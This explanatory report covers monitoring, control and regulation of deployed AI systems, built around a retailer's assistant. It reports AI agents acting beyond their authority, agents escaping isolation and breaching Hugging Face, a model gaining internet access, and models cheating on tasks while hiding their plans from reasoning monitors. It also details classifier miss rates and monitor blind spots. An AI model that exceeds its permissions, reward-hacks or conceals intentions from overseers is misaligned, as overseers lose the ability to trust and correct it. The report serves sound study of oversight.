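People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Most individual requests are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than programmers who are.

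The retailer's staff could develop the same habit while reviewing 500 refunds a day. Sending them fewer, more doubtful cases would help, as would occasionally including a refund they should reject.

### Letting a classifier approve actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier. The agent can read files and edit them within the project without a check. For riskier actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions hidden in a document don't reach the classifier directly.

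The classifier is a two-stage cascade whose first stage leans towards blocking. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real examples, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

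When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach, so a false alarm usually requires only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study of paid testers. In synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so we can learn little from this test about how much the classifier helps. Attacks on OpenAI's Codex succeeded more often, at 19.03% without its equivalent feature and 5.83% with it.

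*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, reports a much less favourable result. In a stress test, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Some of the actions were types that skip the classifier, but auto mode still missed 70% of those that should reach it. The gap between this result and Anthropic's suggests that performance depends heavily on how clearly users state what they allow.

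The retailer can't copy this design directly because Claude Code's classifier treats the user's messages as the source of permission. A customer who asks for a refund can't authorise it, so the retailer's classifier has to check the delivery record and returns policy instead.

### What companies had adopted by late 2026

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and planned to extend it to most Claude apps in late October. According to Anthropic, Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health already use it. At Gusto, auto mode's classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions, though this figure doesn't show how many blocks were correct. Kolluri and colleagues describe a simpler rule in GitHub's Copilot Chat, which can read data freely but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. CaMeL and its successors have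 more formal guarantees, but the results given here come from benchmarks, not live services.

NVIDIA (2026) announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September, arguing that agents need security controls independent of the agent, much as web browsers isolate pages instead of trusting their code. The platform's OpenShell software runs agents in isolated environments. It also manages credentials and checks outgoing requests against a policy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack so that people can approve requests for extra permissions.

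A second component, Sentry, monitors agents from a separate processor. NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are "working with" the platform, which could mean anything from early trials to full use. In Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), Scale AI's chief executive says the company is using the reference design to build systems for business and government customers.

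Neither article reports how many harmful actions the platform stops or how many legitimate ones it blocks. The retailer could try OpenShell on its own servers, since the software is open source and NVIDIA says it can be extended to Arm and Intel systems, but Sentry requires supported NVIDIA hardware. Neither component could determine whether a customer is owed a refund unless the retailer wrote a rule for it.

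## How do operators detect failures in live traffic, and can they train on what they find?

Permissions and spending limits can't prevent a wrong answer. If the assistant starts telling customers they have 90 days to return a parcel instead of 14, it makes no forbidden tool call, and the refund controls all keep working. The retailer can catch this fault only by watching live traffic.

### What each signal can reveal

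| Signal | Faults it reveals quickly | Faults it reveals late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts, run every day | A change in the weights, system prompt or serving code | Bad replies to requests unlike the prompts |
| Model grader on a random sample of conversations | Common errors that its instructions describe | Rare harms, and errors nobody thought to describe |
| Refusal rate | A filter that has become much too strict | Forbidden requests that get through |
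| Complaint rate | Errors that customers notice and dislike | Flattery, and promises that fail days later |
| Mix of topics | New kinds of request | Harm within a familiar topic |
| User reports | Odd faults that no test covers | Harm to someone outside the conversation |

The daily prompts never change, so a clear shift in their score suggests a change in the system or its grader. Complaint and refusal rates also shift when customers' requests change, as they would during a courier strike.

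Refusal rates are especially poor at revealing missed requests. With 95% recall, the retailer's filter flags 5,945 requests a day, 4,995 of them legitimate. If recall fell to 50%, the filter would still flag 5,495, a drop of under 8% that lower Sunday traffic could also cause. User reports may not help either. If the assistant gives a customer a neighbour's address, the neighbour never sees the conversation, and the customer who asked for the address has no reason to complain.

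On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a way to find faults that nobody reports. Reasoning models read real conversations for subtle signs that the assistant failed the user, then diagnose what went wrong. This could reveal errors that a grader's instructions don't cover, but only if the user reacts to them. For example, a customer who is pleased by a false promise of money won't show dissatisfaction until the money fails to arrive.

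Agents are harder to monitor. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University says monitoring tends to miss slow but persistent attempts, coordination among several agents, changes an agent makes to its own logs, and unintended uses of an approved tool. He adds that a monitor can only be as good as the boundary it checks against. The retailer therefore has to write down what its assistant may do before it can expect a monitor to detect a breach.

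### Auditing what the filter let through

The filter passes about 994,000 requests a day, including 50 forbidden ones. Staff could review every flag and confirm that 950 were correct, but they still wouldn't know the filter's recall, because those 950 could be out of 1,000 forbidden requests or 1,900. To find out, they have to examine requests that the filter did not flag.

A random 5% of those requests is about 49,700 a day and should contain 2.5 forbidden ones. Staff can then estimate the total that got through:

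missed ≈ k / s

Here k is the number of forbidden requests in the sample and s is the share of traffic sampled, so each forbidden request found represents 20. One day's audit is very imprecise. It has an 8% chance of containing no forbidden requests, which would suggest perfect recall. Thirty days of audits should contain 75 forbidden requests, enough to place recall between roughly 94% and 96%.

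This assumes that reviewers recognise a forbidden request when they see one. Staff can't read 49,700 requests a day, so a model grader would screen them first. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, staff would have about 250 to check, which would take about eight hours at two minutes each. If staff wrongly confirmed one in a hundred of those, they would add 2.5 false cases a day and double the estimate. Forbidden requests that the grader misses lower the estimate. The retailer can measure both errors by planting requests with known answers in the sample.

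Comparing two filters seems to be a cheaper way to estimate the total number of forbidden requests, but filters tend to miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 1,000 forbidden requests and the first filter catches 950. A second filter catches 780, including 741 of those 950, or 78%. If we assume it also caught 78% of all forbidden requests, we get the correct total of 780 / 0.78, or 1,000. But if the two filters had 775 catches in common, the same method would give 956, leaving out 44 of the 50 requests that the first filter missed.

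The retailer can examine fewer requests by sampling more heavily near the threshold. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed requests are among the 20,000 that scored just below it. Staff could audit all 20,000 and a random 1% of the rest, counting each missed request found in that 1% as 100. Over a month, this gives about the same precision as the 5% audit with 40% fewer requests to examine. It also finds about 40 missed requests a day instead of 2.5. The random 1% is still necessary because only it can reveal forbidden requests that the filter scored as completely harmless. OpenAI has a related tool, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose the most useful data for evaluation.

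### Asking the model about its own conversations

Anthropic screens much of its traffic with a method called self-assessment. After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to judge whether the conversation involved a harmful request. Claude's answer gives the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The server reuses its calculations from the conversation, so each assessment only requires processing the instruction and generating a few tokens.

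*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both missed. At the same rates, the retailer would get about 780 correct flags and nearly 10,000 false alarms a day, too many for staff to review without the priority scores. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that self-assessment only flags conversations and leaves blocking to other safeguards.

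Weekly retraining makes this method riskier for the retailer. Training that makes the assistant refuse fewer forbidden requests could also make it flag fewer of them, and the drop in flags would look like an improvement. The retailer could have the reference version assess a sample of the same conversations, though that version would have to process each one from the beginning.

### What privacy rules prevent

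All these audits require stored conversations. Some business customers insist on zero data retention, under which the supplier keeps no copy of what they send or receive. The supplier can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't audit past traffic or connect requests that look harmless individually.

Anthropic began testing a compromise in November, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys, and automated systems search them for patterns across requests. When they find one, the customer's security team receives a report that contains no prompts or replies.

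Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations, and Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on them. It therefore can't audit this traffic for missed cases or use what the monitor finds there to improve the next filter. Only the customer can check for missed cases, and a small firm may have nobody to do it.

### OpenAI's layers of monitoring

OpenAI watches its own agents much more closely than its customers' traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system that looks for conduct departing from what the company expects, such as deception or unauthorised action. It covers training, evaluations and employees' use of the coding tool Codex. Like some of the filters described earlier, it is a cascade, here with four layers:

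| Layer | What it examines | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The model's internal activations | Passes on anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1. Model reviewer | The recent conversation, written reasoning and tool calls | Passes on signs of deception, unauthorised action or cheating on tests |
| 2. Investigating agent | The agent's full history, with the option of running code in isolation | Alerts staff or passes sensitive cases on |
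| 3. Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents | Decides whether to alert a person |

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes two kinds of investigating agent in Layer 2. One looks for security incidents that may need immediate action, and the other looks for behaviour worth studying. Internal Codex traffic and training runs for the most capable models skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer.

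OpenAI samples the 5% because it is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The sample is more useful for measuring the probes than for protecting against a single event. A dangerous transcript that the probes miss has only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. If the same fault occurs in 20 such transcripts, there is a 64% chance that at least one reaches the reviewer.

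Anthropic reviewed only 0.2% of part of its internal traffic, and sampling at that rate would reduce the 64% to about 4%. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part of the traffic.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the additional computation for monitoring in August at roughly 20% of the inference computation being monitored, though this varied widely between workloads. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI will not bill customers for monitoring and has not disclosed what share of its computation it monitors. If it monitored a quarter, monitoring would increase its total computation by 5%.

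### Alerts, and how far to trust them

When paging is on, the most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some also pause the activity automatically. Under the August rules, staff are expected to pause the activity themselves if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a critical alert is false.

False alarms limit how widely OpenAI can use these paging alerts. Diario TI reports that only training of the most capable models can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other work reach people during office hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity that triggered a critical alert if nobody dismissed the alert within 30 minutes.

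To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the breach. This is weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew what had happened. The original failure was also a gap in coverage, because OpenAI had not turned on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations.

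The September incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access, is better evidence because the monitors were running live. They flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But this is one success reported by the company, and such an account would not include incidents its monitors missed.

Outsiders have tested the system only as it stood on 21 July, before the expansion. In that test, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring between May and July might have gone unreviewed. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found, but it has published no detection rates for the new version. It reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two related models, though it had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol.

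### Stopping a job, and what customers get

An alert is of little use if staff can't stop the model. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that authorises its research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a monitor or an employee orders a stop, the software stops sending model output to the job within 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, which comes from a cache that handles the volume of requests.

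Control Room also fails closed, meaning no research job can get model output if the service breaks down. Researchers lose work in an outage, but no agent can keep running while the stop control is unavailable. For the retailer, failing closed would leave every customer without an assistant. The retailer might instead block only refunds during an outage and let the assistant keep answering questions.

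OpenAI runs a reduced version of its monitoring for customers who use its most capable models with tools. NDTV Profit reports that this version does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause a conversation and ask the user to review it, or send an automatic alert to a business customer's security team. It complies with zero data retention, so it may have less context available. It covers only one of OpenAI's two main programming interfaces, so a retailer using the other would need its own monitor.

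### Retraining filters on flagged requests

The quickest way to use these findings is to retrain the filters, because they are small and retraining them does not change how the assistant writes. But requests flagged by the old filter are a biased sample. In four weeks, the retailer would collect 26,600 forbidden requests that its filter caught and only 70 that the 5% audit found. A new filter trained on this mixture would mostly learn to catch what the old one already caught.

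The retailer can correct the proportions by giving each audited case a weight of 20, since it stands for 20 missed requests. The 70 cases then count as 1,400, or 5% of all forbidden requests, as in live traffic. Weighting doesn't add variety, though, so a filter may still memorise the 70 examples without learning what they have in common. Staff should therefore write new versions of them.

The retailer should also take its harmless examples from audited traffic. If it assumed that every unflagged request was harmless, a million unflagged requests would include about 50 forbidden ones mislabelled as harmless, nearly as many as the audit had found and labelled correctly.

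Flagged traffic is much more useful for reducing false alarms. Staff can find every false alarm by reviewing the flags, and four weeks would give them about 140,000 harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. Training on these alone could make the filter too permissive, so the retailer needs to test the retrained filter's recall before deploying it. The test set must come from outside the flagged traffic, because the old filter has perfect recall on requests it flagged.

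A second monitor with different weaknesses can catch what the first one misses. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found and has helped the company improve its other classifiers.

Operators can also turn the failures they find into tests, which avoids training on them directly. In July, OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after employees' use revealed new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that existing tests had missed these failures, so the company used the failures to build new evaluations. OpenAI then restored access for a limited group, according to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026).

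### Why a penalty can teach concealment

The obvious next step is to train the model itself, lowering its reward whenever a monitor catches misconduct. This can go wrong when the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning. In an invented example, cheating on a task gains a model some extra reward, g, and a penalty λ applies if the monitor catches it, which happens with probability d:

average gain from cheating = g − λ · d

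Suppose the gain from cheating, g, is 1 and the penalty for being caught, λ, is 2. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating that the model describes openly, the average gain is −0.8, so honesty earns more reward. If it catches only 20% when the model leaves the plan out of its reasoning, the average gain is 0.6. Training then favours cheating with the plan left out over both open cheating and honesty. The penalty would have to exceed 5 to make honesty the best choice, and it would have to rise further if the model got better at concealment.

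OpenAI found this effect in experiments published in 2025. According to thezvi's summary in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, models under enough training pressure learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning and still cheated extensively. With lighter pressure, including the monitor in the reward made models more capable and better behaved. A small penalty may therefore appear to work before it starts teaching models to hide their intentions, and the monitor's alerts would not show when that happened.

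Reasoning can become less informative in other ways too. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra's system card describes a substantial decline in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI says that its advanced models have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. This makes the information that remains in the reasoning more valuable.

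### Leaving the reward unchanged

When a training example triggers a misalignment monitor, OpenAI keeps the example in training and leaves its reward unchanged. Discarding flagged examples would favour concealment, because training would still reinforce the cheating that the monitor had missed.

The drawback is that misconduct goes unpunished, so a model that earns a high score by cheating keeps that score and learns to cheat more. OpenAI lets the problem get worse in the short term to preserve its ability to see it, which is reasonable only if staff act on what they see.

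Operators can act on what they find by correcting the task. Suppose a coding exercise gives full marks to a program that skips the hard cases. Once a monitor flags this, staff can add those cases to the test, and the program will fail regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI's August post describes similar work, including better reward models and fewer opportunities to exploit graders. It also describes training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, though a model could still learn only to sound honest if the grader can't check its account.

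Corrections can indirectly favour models that hide misconduct. If staff keep adjusting the training until the monitor stops raising alarms, the resulting model may behave well or may just be better at hiding its behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* calls the disappearance of visible misconduct ambiguous for this reason. One precaution is to reserve a monitor for measurement and never use it to choose between training methods. Anthropic takes a step in this direction with a separate monitor that looks for reward hacking in training data. Diario TI reports that the company does not train its models against this monitor.

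Probes can check a model's behaviour without relying on its written reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells tools for this kind of analysis, so independent tests would be useful. Penalising a model whenever a probe flags it could teach the model to avoid the signal while still reward hacking.

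The retailer faces a milder version of the problem even if it trains only on worked examples. If it drops every conversation in which its grader detects a false refund promise, the training data will still contain the false promises that the grader misses. After several months, the grader might detect far fewer false promises even though customers receive as many as before. Staff can check by comparing a random sample of promised refunds with the payment records, which don't depend on how the assistant words its promises.

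## What do regulators require when a deployed model is changed?

No regulator has to approve the retailer's weekly adapter, but some operators retrain models that must be assessed before use, such as software that helps treat patients. An approval covers the tested version, and retraining produces a different one. Requiring approval for every new version would make weekly updates impossible wherever a review takes months, but without any such requirement, operators would soon be using a model that had not been reviewed.

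### Planned and unplanned changes in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for certain purposes in eight areas, including employment and education. The provider, usually the system's developer, must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

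The retailer's customer-service assistant probably falls outside this category. But if the retailer adapted it to rank job applicants, the retailer would become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, would then require the system's original provider to provide documentation, known failure modes and some technical access. The original provider would be exempt from these duties if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

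Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a change is substantial under Article 3(23) if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. EU guidance on product rules suggests that the provider need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

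Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A weekly run that engineers start by hand might not fit that description, but the general definition of a substantial change also excludes changes planned at the first assessment.

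Unplanned changes are harder to classify. Schnurr considers a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications and periodically retrains it on the latest 12 months of data. Retraining might shift the system's accuracy slightly between demographic groups. The retailer might also lower the cutoff for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without changing any weights. Schnurr doesn't settle how to classify either change, but lists new filters, guardrails and safety thresholds among the changes that could affect compliance. An operator could therefore need a new assessment after loosening a filter, even without retraining the model.

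The provider has some control over what regulators require after a change, because it decides how much the first assessment covers. A plan that allowed any update with accuracy above 50% would permit almost all of them and offer no protection. For most of the listed purposes, including employment, the provider also carries out the assessment itself. Authorities can challenge the result later, but no independent body has to approve the plan first.

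The Act's rules on testing also complicate staged releases. The Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. A separate procedure allows real-world tests of high-risk systems, with conditions that include a testing plan, registration and participants' informed consent. Schnurr notes that an A/B test of an updated system could count as either research or deployment of the modified version. If it counts as deployment and the change is substantial, the provider needs the new assessment before any customer sees the updated system.

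### Feedback loops, monitoring and incidents

Under Article 15(4) of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that the system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops that remain. A hiring system could create a loop by training only on people the company hired. If it wrongly ranked older applicants low, few of them would get jobs, and the next training set would contain little evidence of the mistake. Having people assess a random sample of low-ranked applicants would supply some of that evidence.

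Finding this kind of bias may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. The 2026 amendments let providers process such data in exceptional cases, when other data would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written monitoring plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Most reports go to national authorities, but they generally go to the Commission's AI Office when the same company developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model.

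These duties do not apply yet. The amendments postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

Systems already on the market when the requirements start do not have to meet them until their design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to release early and describe later updates as minor. It could also discourage safety improvements that would bring the whole system under the new rules.

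### The compute test for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the retailer's base model. A company that modifies one becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original.

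Frequent small updates fall far below this threshold. Suppose the retailer's base model has 70 billion weights and its supplier trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ in total, and the threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. Training on the retailer's 50,000 weekly conversations, at 1,000 tokens each, takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. Even if the retailer had to add all its weekly runs together, it would take 100,000 weeks, or about 1,900 years, to reach the threshold.

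If the retailer could not find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission would use a third of 10²³ operations as the threshold for a model without systemic risk. The retailer would reach that threshold after about 30 years.

The original developer never reaches such a threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the guidelines treat all of the developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that updated its model every five hours would still legally have one model, and its existing duties would continue.

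The amount of computation an update uses is a poor measure of its effect on safety. In the 2023 experiments, as few as ten harmful examples were enough to undo a model's safety training, and training on them takes almost no computation. The threshold can still be defended because it determines who takes on a model provider's duties, not whether an update is safe. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every fine-tuning should create a new model. Without a limit, thousands of small firms would have to document models they had barely changed. If one of them used its model for hiring, the high-risk rules would still apply to that system.

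### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. The FDA can authorise future changes together with the original device under a predetermined change control plan. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's main contents: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their effects.

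Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make each change it covers without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need a new application. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer can get permission in advance only if the FDA accepts its plan.

The following plan is a made-up example, not an FDA template. It covers an assistant that reads messages from adults recovering from surgery and flags the ones a nurse should answer at once. The manufacturer retrains the assistant every week.

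| Part of the plan | What it might say |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New adapter weights, and an alert threshold within a set range |
| Changes outside the plan | A new base model, messages from children, or treatment advice |
| Training data | New messages that two nurses have labelled after learning what happened to the patient |
| Validation | The candidate may miss at most two percentage points more urgent messages than the version the FDA reviewed, with separate limits on false alarms and for each age group |
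| Release | A shadow run, then one hospital, then the rest, with the previous version ready to restore |
| Expected effects | Better recognition of new wording, but possibly more missed emergencies or unnecessary calls |
| Protection against those effects | A nurse reads every message within four hours, and one missed emergency linked to an update stops further releases |

If the plan covered only the adapter, the manufacturer could release a new model each week but could not adjust the alert threshold to suit it.

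The validation rule would also limit how often the manufacturer could retrain. Suppose the authorised version misses 5% of urgent messages, and half of the messages the candidate misses are ones the authorised version also misses. If the two versions are equally good, the manufacturer needs about 770 urgent test messages for an 80% chance of passing. A hospital that receives 10,000 messages a week, 1% of them urgent, would take nearly eight weeks to supply that many. The manufacturer would have to retrain less often, collect messages from eight such hospitals, or reuse each test set for several candidates, which makes the results less reliable.

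### Disclosure under US state laws

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires disclosure rather than approval. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than were used to train the retailer's base model in the example above. National Law Review explains that these developers must publish a transparency report at or before the release of a new or substantially modified model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, while those with less revenue can publish a less detailed report.

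This rule sets no numerical threshold for "substantially modified." A developer that updates its model weekly would publish 52 reports a year if every update counted, and few people would read them. If only large updates counted, the developer could change the model considerably through small ones without ever having to publish a report.

Some duties apply whether or not a developer releases a model. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) describes a rule requiring large developers to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, so they could have to report a dangerous fault even if it came from an update too small to need a transparency report.

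California's frontier AI law focuses on catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the thresholds as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A sycophantic update like GPT-4o's would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. That deadline is much shorter than California's normal one, and leaves a developer less time to work out which of several recent updates caused the incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB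 53* compares the two states, but it was written when the RAISE Act was still a bill.

At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) proposes categories of monitoring and lists unsolved problems, based on three workshops and a literature review. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. An operator can use the report to look for gaps in its monitoring, but following it does not satisfy any of the legal duties above.

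### Can a regulator approve the updates in advance?

Supporters of change plans argue that a regulator can approve the procedure that produces and tests each version, which would answer critics' objection that approval before release cannot cover weights that keep changing. This argument is convincing for most current systems, because even a five-hour loop produces separate versions that can each be put through the approved tests.

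But the procedure depends on the quality of those tests. OpenAI's review process for GPT-4o had no test for sycophancy, so a regulator that had approved the process would have approved the same mistake. An authorised plan therefore needs a way to add tests after an incident, and someone other than the manufacturer should confirm that staff follow the plan. Developers' own safety cases do not provide that independent check.

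Small changes can also add up, so Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. He wants routine updates to remain exempt and warns that the reviews would add to companies' compliance costs. His paper belongs to a project that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from light rules on updates. Even so, the reviews would help catch cumulative changes that could be missed when each update is judged separately. Comparing every candidate each week with the version the regulator assessed, as in the medical plan above, would serve a similar purpose.

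A plan for one system may also omit others that depend on it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses AI to estimate the risk of surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to trigger alarms about a patient's recovery. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but changes the meaning of its scores. The alarm system may then perform worse, although nobody has modified it. A regulator could require the manufacturer to test connected systems too, but the manufacturer may not know which systems each hospital has connected.

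Approving the procedure would be much less effective if the model's weights changed during use. A manufacturer could save and test a copy of the model every hour, but patients would already have relied on the versions in between. The regulator could require the system to answer patients with the last tested copy while a separate copy learned. Each update would then have to pass a test before it reached a patient, but the copy in use would no longer be learning.
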